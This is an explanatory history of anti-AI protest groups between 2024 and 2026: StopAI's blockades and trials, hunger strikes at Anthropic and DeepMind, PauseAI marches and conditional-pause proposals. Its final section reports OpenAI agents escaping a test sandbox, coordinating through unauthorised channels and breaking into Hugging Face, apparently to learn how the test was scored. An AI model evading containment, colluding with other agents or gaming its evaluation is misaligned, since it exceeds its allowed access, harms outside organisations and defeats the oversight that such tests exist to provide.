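StopAI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, grew out of Kirchner's No AGI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Morgan (2026) reported in *Inside the AI resistance* that the two men had met through PauseAI and bonded over the idea of civil resistance.

Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician who had studied neuroscience, moved from Seattle to start StopAI. Reichstadter had owned a jewellery business in Florida and left two teenage children in Miami. Wynd Kaufmyn, who joined them in the blockades, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* described the group as mostly a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland.

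Reichstadter had done this sort of thing before. In April 2022 he went without food for two weeks outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor, to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, and said in a video from up there that "civil resistance works". (The ruling stands.)

StopAI wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence, its interim leader, Matthew Hall, told the local radio station KALW (2025). Its members often say AGI instead and do not seem to care much about the difference. Kirchner argued that the ban should be permanent because nobody can prove that something smarter than humans will stay safe forever. He said it might eventually want something that leads to human extinction, just as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

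PauseAI's proposed pause might also never end, so the two groups' demands could have the same effect in practice. StopAI broke with PauseAI mainly over the tactics its members were willing to use.

### Blocking the doors

StopAI listed its first three blockades in an invitation to its founders' trial. On 12 September 2024 they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building on Third Street. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due in court on 6 January 2025 over all three, though they expected a delay.

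StopAI had announced the October sit-in in advance, down to the hour. It claimed that a small number of people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. One of its organisers was more cautious in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post published before the sit-in, writing that a small group could make trouble for OpenAI and get the public's attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The post also said that StopAI refused to work with any activist who was not committed to nonviolence.

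The more modest claim is much easier to believe, because programmers can work from home and the chips that train OpenAI's models are in data centres, not at the Florida Street office.

People who read the plan asked what would happen if OpenAI sued. An organiser answered that Kirchner had no money and that a lawsuit might be a great opportunity to argue the case against OpenAI in public. The organiser cited the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March of the American civil rights movement as precedents for civil disobedience. Both could call on far more people than StopAI had.

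The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street, and he and others sat down in front. Kirchner told onlookers through a bullhorn that the company was building something its own leaders "admit could kill us all".

OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused the offer, which PauseAI would have accepted, so the police detained several of them, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, and cut the chain.

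It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the chain can't have kept many people from their work. The action made sense only as a way to get attention, which is also the purpose of PauseAI's pickets. StopAI's members faced much more serious consequences, including arrest, but reporters could write about an arrest months later, when the case reached court, and StopAI took full advantage of that.

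### The subpoena and the trial

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn admitted blocking OpenAI's business but pleaded not guilty because they wanted a jury to hear why they had done it. Their defence was necessity, which excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a more serious harm. StopAI said the trial would be the first time anyone had asked "a jury of normal people" about the threat of extinction from AI.

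In early November 2025, a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. The story made national news. Reichstadter said Altman received the subpoena because of the blockades, which is true in that there would have been no trial without the charges. Altman's lawyers contested the subpoena, and a court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's 2026 article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

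On 4 December, before the trial, Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters despite a judge's order to stay away. He had announced the visit the day before. Police arrested him, and the next day he was in the county jail without bond.

The trial was delayed until 2026, and Kaufmyn was the first of the group to face a jury in San Francisco. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had helped with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, testified for her. In June the jury rejected the necessity defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

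Kaufmyn's lawyer said the judge then dismissed the first of these because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Press reports in August still listed all four. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She started her sentence on 14 August 2026.

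Only the jurors know why the necessity defence failed, but it was always going to be difficult. A defendant generally has to show that the danger was immediate and that no lawful alternative would have worked. Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, which is not soon enough to count as immediate in court. The police had also offered her a lawful alternative a few feet away.

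District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Her office's account doesn't describe anyone in danger, though a chained door would be a hazard to anyone still inside.

International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* called Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been in jail eight months earlier, so it is safer to call Kaufmyn the first to serve a sentence for one. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supported her, telling reporters that she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is weakened by the fact that Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting against, which people could see for themselves was unjust. Kaufmyn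 broke a trespass law she does not oppose, to draw attention to a danger that her audience cannot see and many experts dispute.

### Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Between the blockades and the subpoena, Reichstadter held a legal protest, a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He set up a folding chair and a chalkboard there on 1 September 2025 and took only water, electrolytes and vitamins.

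Reichstadter called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to stop at once and help repair the harm they had already done. He delivered a letter to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking for an immediate halt to frontier development. He also wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei had arguably acknowledged the risk in 2023, when he signed the extinction statement, and this was part of Reichstadter's complaint. Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* quotes him accusing the companies of "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

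A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who had interviewed Holly Elmore about her protests, began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet joined him. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter "because we are in an emergency" and called on everyone at DeepMind to do all they could to stop the AI race.

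His more specific request was for Demis Hassabis to commit publicly to releasing no new frontier models if the other major laboratories made the same commitment, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

This was a better demand than Reichstadter's. Anthropic could not have stopped alone without leaving frontier development to its rivals, whereas a conditional promise would not require Hassabis to act until everyone else had made the same promise. The demand also went further than PauseAI's 2023 request that companies support a pause in principle, because it would commit them to act once the condition was met. Its weakness was that it covered only "releasing" models, so a company could keep the promise and go on training stronger ones in private, which is where most of the protesters think the danger lies. Trazzi's marches in 2026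 demanded a conditional pause on training.

Trazzi announced on Thursday 11 September that he had stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. He had fasted for about a week at most, but his exact start date is unclear. Particle.news reported that he was on his fourth day when Reichstadter had fasted for about a week, which suggests he started on 4 or 5 September. The San Francisco Standard (2025) wrote that he and Sheremet had begun "six days prior", which could mean 5 September or, if counted from the reporter's call with Sheremet on Saturday 13 September, 7 September. Sheremet was still fasting on 13 September, and talked to Reichstadter by video from outside DeepMind.

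Reichstadter's hunger strike lasted 30 days, until about the end of the month. He later said he ended it because his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei never answered him, and Morgan reported that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the strikes.

Their silence is not very surprising. A prisoner's hunger strike puts pressure on a government because the government is responsible for keeping the prisoner alive. Anthropic had no such duty to a man on the pavement, and it could expect him to stop before he died. An executive who gave in would also have encouraged other people to go on hunger strike. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, among others, covered the strikes, and one man's strike got at least as much attention as most of PauseAI's coordinated protest days.

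### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

In a statement on 22 November 2025, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, StopAI said that earlier that week one of its founders, Kirchner, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. One of its leaders said that Kirchner had punched him. The group said that the attack and things Kirchner had said made its members fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. It expelled him and warned the police and OpenAI.

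Kirchner posted on X shortly before 4 am on Friday 21 November that he was no longer part of StopAI. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to a message to staff quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, the company had information that someone from StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

Kirchner was supposed to be at the courthouse that morning. StopAI had invited the press to hear the three defendants speak. In the invitation, which Techdirt reprinted, he equated letting OpenAI build superintelligence with allowing the murder of people he loved. He did not attend the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

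That warrant was for missing a hearing about the blockades, not for the alleged assault or the alleged threat. Both accusations come from StopAI. The police and OpenAI seem to have been acting on StopAI's warning, so the lockdown does not confirm that Kirchner threatened anyone. The group said it feared that he might obtain a weapon, not that he had one. He has not given his side publicly, and no court has tested the accusations.

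No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. When a reporter asked Kaufmyn about him before her trial, she turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch, saying "We're worried about you and we really care about you".

StopAI later told Goldman that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. If so, Reichstadter seems to have kept some ties to the group. He stood beside Kaufmyn at the press conference before her trial, and Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with StopAI.

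### Why one group broke the law and the other would not

PauseAI US responded to the lockdown by explaining how it differed from StopAI. In a statement also included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said its job was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", though it believes that AI companies are putting the whole world at risk. A blockade tries to force a company to act without threatening violence, but the people inside cannot easily tell how far the protesters are prepared to go.

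StopAI's members thought they had run out of time for that approach. Speaking of the risk of extinction within three years, Kaufmyn said, "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," and asked her listeners what they would do. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat, and thought everyone who understood the danger had a responsibility to act.

Her question is fair, and it is awkward for both PauseAI and StopAI. PauseAI's founder also said in 2023 that he saw a real chance of superintelligence within months. If OpenAI really were about to kill everyone, many people would think force was justified, so anyone who makes such claims needs a separate reason to stay peaceful. StopAI had a rule against violence, and when its members came to believe that one of their founders had abandoned it, they reported him. That speaks well of them, but it also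 shows that they did not think the rule would stop him.

No company changed anything in response to a blockade or a fast, whereas PauseAI's lawful campaign against Google DeepMind at least got the company to name some of its outside testers. StopAI hadn't grown much. Its press conferences in 2026 drew about 20 people, and only one news outlet came to the one before the trial. By then Kaufmyn was saying that the group should protest at City Hall because politicians were "the ones that need to stop those companies", which was much the same conclusion PauseAI had reached in 2023.

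Some people worried about AI thought neither kind of protest was the best approach. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credited quiet work inside government with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's safety institute. Those results were more substantial than anything protesters could claim, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

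### Amsterdam, December 2025

In the month that Reichstadter went back to jail, PauseAI held a lawful protest in Amsterdam. It called on the Dutch government and the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence. ASML makes machines that print circuits onto silicon, and it is the only company that makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips.

This was a smarter place to apply pressure than OpenAI's office, because training a frontier model requires advanced chips that nobody can currently make without ASML. The Dutch government already decides which countries may buy ASML's best machines, so the protesters were asking it to extend an existing power.

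The demand would be hard to carry out as worded. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to OpenAI or Google, and a chipmaker can use the same machine to make processors for phones and AI data centres. To keep chips away from the companies building superintelligence, the government would have to control how ASML's customers used their machines or who they sold the chips to, and most of those customers are outside the Netherlands. Neither the government nor ASML seems to have replied publicly, and there appears to be no published turnout figure.

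## January to June 2026: marches of hundreds in London and San Francisco

PauseAI held its first protest of 2026 in Brussels on 23 February, when about 100 people, by its count, demonstrated outside the European Parliament. In May 2023, five of its members had stood outside a Microsoft office in the same city. On 28 February about 300 people marched in London, and in March between 150 and 200 marched in San Francisco.

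### Brussels and New Delhi

The Brussels protesters had police permission for an hour on Place du Luxembourg, where they set up a large black box to represent AI models whose workings nobody understands. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2026) asked the European Union to open negotiations on a global treaty to pause frontier development. It also wanted governments to monitor computing power and require safety tests before companies trained bigger models.

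This treaty was milder than the one PauseAI had proposed in 2024, which would have banned training any model more powerful than GPT-4 unless the developer could guarantee safety. The group now wanted to halt development "beyond the current state of the art" and to make further development depend on "demonstrable progress" in safety research. The change was sensible, because by 2026 many people were already using models that exceeded the old limit. But progress is much easier to claim than guaranteed safety, and PauseAI did not say how much progress would be enough.

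The protest came at the end of another PauseCon, the group's training event, so many of the protesters were probably visiting volunteers. The organisers had moved the event from December because Christmas was keeping people away and the computer scientist Stuart Russell could attend on the new date, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* (2025).

At a conference inside the parliament that morning, Russell told members that most experts put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 50%, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. Bove (2026) had reported the same comparison five days earlier in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires 17% of the time, which is within his range. His claim about "most experts" has weaker support.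 In the survey that protesters cited in 2023, slightly less than half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, even with other disasters included.

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Shortly afterward, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had to explain what Europe could do without the United States. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes him as answering that the Paris climate agreement came about despite years of American resistance, and that Europe's data protection law changed how companies worldwide handle data. He said the framework should be ready when the American administration changes. He also pointed to ASML, the target of PauseAI's Amsterdam protest in December, whose chip machines use optics from Carl Zeiss in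 Germany.

The chip machines are his best argument, because no American company can easily replace them. Data protection is a weaker precedent. Companies obey the European law because they want European customers, but a company can train a model in Texas without selling anything in Europe. A climate agreement still does some good when one large country stays out, because everyone else's cuts count, but a pause without the country that has most of the leading AI companies would achieve very little.

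Some members of the parliament were sympathetic. Saskia Bricmont said that political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development", and Brando Benifei, who had worked on the EU's AI Act, agreed that loss of control was a real threat. PauseAI quoted four of the parliament's 720 members by name. The parliament cannot open treaty negotiations without the member governments, who make that decision. At the conference, politicians PauseAI had been emailing for years heard its case, but the event did not bring a treaty much closer.

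No protest against frontier AI seems to have taken place at the New Delhi summit of 16 to 20 February. PauseAI had listed protests for each of the three earlier summits, but for this one it asked supporters to sign a petition and email policymakers. A protest inside the venue on the last day, which could easily be mistaken for one about AI, was against a trade agreement with the United States, according to NDTV (2026). Members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, marched shirtless into a hall, carrying T-shirts with pictures of Narendra Modi and Donald Trump and slogans such as "PM is compromised", according to Rediff's *Youth Congress workers' shirtless protest disrupts AI Summit* (2026). ThePrint reported that the protest lasted a few minutes.

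### 28 February: from OpenAI to Google in London

PauseAI UK organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug campaigns for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should be developed. According to Real Media, the group opposes the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not AI itself.

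A third partner, Assemble, also promotes citizens' assemblies. An Extinction Rebellion text reposted in Salleh's *for concern of biocultural regionalists* (2026) also names the groups Mad Youth Organize and Blaksox.

The march started at about noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. It went through King's Cross to Meta, then to Google DeepMind and finally to Google's main offices, with speeches at each stop. It briefly held up traffic on a main road. Afterwards, the organisers offered free food and a discussion in a Bloomsbury church, according to their sign-up form, *March Against The Machines* (2026).

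PauseAI demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support "a pause in principle" by saying they would support one if everyone else stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were honouring a treaty. In October 2023 PauseAI had asked only for support in principle, without stating these conditions. It also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced "no new legislation, not even a consultation".

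None of the four companies seems to have replied. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said in the PauseAI press release that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last". That was not quite true. He later acknowledged that the February 2025 protest had been unusually small, and said this was because he had been too busy to organise it properly.

PauseAI put the turnout at "more than 300" and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), written by a marcher, also gives a guess of 300, with 80% confidence that the true figure was between 200 and 500. Miller later admitted that his count was very uncertain because he could not see the whole crowd at once from any one spot.

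Two other estimates differ widely from these. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the crowd at 100, but he was describing the opening rally, and people often join a march late. A volunteer in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed to have marched with "thousands". Nothing supports this, and the Extinction Rebellion text that Salleh reposted gives the figure as "nearly 300".

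News reports of a later London march repeated the figure of more than 300 that November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which includes interviews by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) both used almost the same words as PauseAI's press release. They are probably repeating PauseAI's count, so they are not further evidence for it. About 300 is still a good estimate, because a reporter and a rather critical marcher also arrived at it.

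### How several grievances made a bigger crowd

PauseAI had expected just over 100 people. Much of the additional turnout came through Pull the Plug and the other partner groups, because each could invite supporters who would not have come to a PauseAI protest.

Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators who were angry that AI companies had used artists' work without permission. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A speaker who had won a court case against Apple over its app store prices hardly mentioned AI. Fournes told the crowd that its members disagreed about many things but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

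People can more easily join a march against something that has already hurt them than one against a disaster they have to imagine. An illustrator who has lost commissions does not need to be persuaded that AI can do harm. The coalition also had experienced help from Lurken, who had co-founded a movement skilled at drawing large crowds to street protests.

The two partners' shares of the crowd are disputed. Miller said PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one, but Miller thought PauseAI had received more sign-ups. Using Miller's equal split, someone estimated that about 150 people had come for a pause. Miller thought this was a bit low because many people supported both groups. Even 150 would be at least twice the 60 to 75 who came to the DeepMind protest the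 previous June.

The coalition made the demand harder to hear. One protester, who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. He was glad to chant "Pause AI", but much less glad to hear speeches against monopolies and nuclear power, or chants telling "techbros" to get "back in the basement". He went home thinking that he had mostly added to the numbers of a general protest against big technology companies. PauseAI UK's members argued for days afterwards about whether to use the word "techbro".

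At his table in the church, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said the only thing they all agreed on was that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. A company could do this without changing how it trains models. The discussion had less authority than a real citizens' assembly, which is chosen to represent the whole population, because everyone in the church had just been on a march against AI.

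Lurken told Transformer that people did not have to choose between present harms and future ones. She was right for one afternoon, but the choice becomes harder when a company or government offers the coalition something, and the partners won't know how united they are until that happens. Payment for past work, for example, might satisfy an artist but would not satisfy PauseAI.

### The Pentagon dispute

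In the week of the march, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the US military's use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic later sued to undo the supply chain risk designation.

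Transformer's reporter expected the subject to come up in every conversation at the march, but the people he asked had not been following it. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, mentioned it in a speech about the dangers of autonomous weapons. Another speaker apparently believed that Anthropic had given in. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought news about Anthropic and the war with Iran had taken some coverage away from the march.

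The dispute brought the protesters with "QuitGPT" signs to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco a few days later. They objected to OpenAI's contract with the military, and they could punish the company by switching to another chatbot. People worried about extinction didn't have that option, because Anthropic, which looked better on surveillance and weapons, was still training frontier models as fast as it could. Less than three weeks later, Michaël Trazzi held his own protest in San Francisco, starting outside Anthropic.

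### 21 March: three companies in San Francisco

Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind the previous September, led a campaign called Stop the AI Race. On Saturday 21 March its supporters gathered at noon outside Anthropic on Howard Street, walked south to OpenAI, and then went west to Elon Musk's xAI on 18th Street, where protesters had picketed OpenAI in 2023. They finished at Dolores Park.

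They wanted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk to promise publicly that they would pause frontier development if every other major laboratory did the same. Stop The AI Race (2026) argued in its invitation that the companies were already close to saying this.

The best example was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that he would be open to a pause on those terms. According to PauseAI, he was answering the reporter Emily Chang. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* recalls his exact words as "I think so" and expresses a wish that he had been more committed. PauseAI still counted it as a win ("one down, two to go"). It was a real concession from the head of a leading laboratory, and close to what Trazzi had fasted for. But Trazzi had asked for a commitment, and an answer to an interviewer does not bind Google to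 anything.

Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. Stop the AI Race also cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing if another laboratory gets closer to AGI. The promise applies only to a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously, and OpenAI decides which rivals qualify.

In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This helped Trazzi's argument, since if Anthropic would not stop alone because its rivals were too close, the obvious thing to ask for was a promise that bound them too.

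### How a conditional pause is supposed to work

The head of an AI company may prefer that everyone stop rather than race, but still refuse to stop alone because competitors would take the company's customers and build the dangerous system anyway. If the heads of all the companies think this way, they will all keep racing, even though each would prefer that everyone stop. A promise to stop only if competitors also stop avoids this problem.

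The demand in March, that each company pause "if every other lab does the same", could mean two things. If each company promises to pause once the others have paused, they can all keep their word and still keep developing AI indefinitely, each waiting for another to go first. If each promises to pause once the others have made the same promise, the pause begins as soon as the last company signs. Trazzi's demand during the hunger strike had used the second wording. PauseAI wants everyone to pause at the same time under a treaty, which avoids the waiting but requires governments to negotiate the treaty first.

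Trazzi still had good reasons to begin with companies. There were only a few of them, their leaders had already said the risk was real, and the US government was showing no interest in a pause. Days before the march, the White House had published a plan for national AI legislation. President Trump wanted Congress to protect children better but limit the companies' liability (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

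A public promise could also change what governments think is possible. A legislator who proposes a pause now will probably be told that the industry would never accept it. That would be much harder to say if every chief executive had promised to accept one. A speaker at the march wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that the companies should be telling everyone they want to stop and would gladly do so if governments could solve the coordination problem.

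The demand appealed to people who would have avoided a general protest against AI. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) says he joined the campaign's next march, in July, because the "elegance" of the request impressed him, and that he would have stayed away from a march whose message was just that AI is bad.

### Would China stop, and could anyone check?

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. The economist Christian Catalini put it this way in July, during an argument about a letter from AI company employees: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted him.)

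Trazzi's demand already allows for this, because its condition covers every major laboratory in the world. An American company that made the promise could continue for as long as a Chinese competitor did. The objection therefore does not show that making the promise would be dangerous, but it does suggest that the pause might never begin, because any one major laboratory could prevent it by refusing. A cynical chief executive who expected this could make the promise for the praise without changing anything.

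Anthropic has come to a similar view of what a pause would need. Fudan University explained in a commentary on one of the company's reports that Anthropic expected a pause by one laboratory to achieve much less than a joint one, and that leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions. The university concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

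Checking that every company had stopped would be harder than getting them all to promise. A company that suspected its rivals of training in secret would have a strong reason to do the same. Trazzi told Campbell that he thought enforcement would be possible once every company had agreed to the condition, and his campaign's earlier invitation (Stop The AI Race, 2026) mentioned independent auditors. It is reasonable to seek agreement first, since nobody will pay for inspectors before there is an agreement to inspect, but Trazzi's answer does not explain how the inspectors would detect cheating.

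Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a more detailed agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit dangerous AI research and the size of training runs. They made verification central because they assumed that the two countries would not trust each other. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts want a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.

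Inspectors could probably find a very large training run by tracking chips and electricity, as PauseAI had proposed in 2024. Research is harder to police because a small team can use ordinary computers to discover more efficient ways to train models. A company that collected such discoveries during a pause could jump ahead as soon as it ended. A pause on large training runs would be easier to verify than the pause on all "frontier AI development" that the marchers demanded, but it would leave more room for dangerous progress.

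None of these problems is a good reason for Amodei, Altman or Musk to refuse the promise. If a pause proved impossible to verify, the condition would not be met and they could carry on. None of the three appears to have made the promise in response to the march.

### Nearly 200 or dozens

exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reported that nearly 200 people marched, which was also Trazzi's figure. Campbell, reporting for local television, saw "dozens" outside Anthropic. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) also said "dozens", but its account follows Campbell's so closely that it was probably based on hers.

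Both figures could be right. Campbell was describing the crowd at the first stop, and the London march had also looked much smaller at its opening rally. Trazzi's figure may come from his campaign page, which shows that 189 people "went" but counts registrations. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the speakers, recalls about 50 marchers celebrating in Dolores Park afterwards and about a hundred other people, which suggests a total of about 150 if he meant that the others had marched too. A range of 150 to 200 seems fair. This is several times the estimated 30 to 40 people at the San Francisco protest of October 2023, and the speaker's claim that the march was the largest American protest about AI safety is plausible. He added that protests about data centres and other complaints against AI had probably been larger.

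The crowd was much more uniform than the one in London. The speaker thought most of the marchers believed that AI was quite likely to escape human control and kill everyone. He was impressed that they had come, because few people like them had turned out for PauseAI's earlier protests. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, came straight from his son's birthday party and talked about one day telling the boy about the adults who had protested so that he could grow up.

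Trazzi's campaign had handed out flyers, but the speaker thought almost everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. He compared recruiting marchers to getting people to see your band at a local bar. Relying on personal connections was an easy way to gather 200 people in a city full of AI researchers, but it would work much less well where fewer people knew an AI researcher. The march ended in Dolores Park, where hundreds of people unconnected to it were enjoying the sun. Many of them were watching a man whose friends had taped him to a tree for his birthday and were covering him in cake ingredients.

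## July to September 2026: protests before and after the rogue-agent incidents

Michaël Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, held its second San Francisco march on Saturday 11 July 2026. Between 200 and 400 people came, probably more than in March. Five days later the public learned of a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's AI agents. In September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many people quickly joined PauseAI, but the next march in San Francisco was very small.

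### 11 July: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The marchers met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street bridge to Anthropic and went on to Google DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) quoted the campaign's single demand, that the head of every major AI company "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". The word "credibly" lets a company wait for some proof that its rivals have stopped before it pauses.

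The campaign also called for an international agreement, covering China, to temporarily halt the training of stronger models, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle. People could keep using existing models, and researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety. PauseAI wants something very similar, and protesters held up a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's offices.

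The marchers had more varied complaints than in March, when one speaker thought most of the crowd feared extinction. Financial Express listed rising rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk. Signs ranged from "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" to "Stop slop", a complaint about low-quality AI output. The newspaper linked the anger over jobs to a count by the website Layoffs.fyi of more than 120,000 workers laid off at 228 technology companies. That count covers layoffs for any reason, so it does not measure how many people lost their jobs to AI.

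A pause would do little about some of these complaints. Existing models would stay in use, so an employer who had already replaced staff with one could keep using it. A pause might prevent the next round of job losses and slow the building of data centres, but a marcher worried about the rent would probably see no difference for years.

The crowd included students, longtime residents and people who worked in AI. Aleesa Carbo, a Johns Hopkins student, was on a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, some of whom go on to work for Anthropic. She told the Chronicle that protests alone might not change much but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

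Trazzi led chants that swore at Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He also told the crowd that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". If that is true, the two men are partly trapped, and it is a bit odd to swear at them for continuing. But they could have promised to stop if others did, without stopping first, and neither had.

Reports of the turnout differ. The Chronicle reported "over 200", and Financial Express wrote "about 400" without giving a source. Hunter (2026), who was there taking pictures, wrote "hundreds" in *Photos*, a report for the local news site Mission Local, which fits either number. The two figures are compatible, because 400 is also over 200, but the lower one is better sourced, since it comes from a local newspaper whose reporter talked to the marchers. Even 200 would be at the top of the range for March.

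None of the protesters came because of rogue agents. The attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, happened to begin on the day of the march. OpenAI's agents may have been carrying it out while the protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters. But Hugging Face did not disclose the break-in until 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

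### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other computers. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Yeni Şafak wrote that the agents got around the network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

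METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a short investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on another company. METR thought the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could do well in the test.

According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, in which its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April.

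Protesters had been saying since 2023 that developers could not make their systems stay within limits. Their evidence at the time was jailbreaking, which requires a user who wants the model to misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to attack it, which is much better evidence for the protesters' claim. The break-in still falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction, since the agents did not permanently escape OpenAI's control and were not trying to hurt anyone.

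### August: Washington and Bellevue

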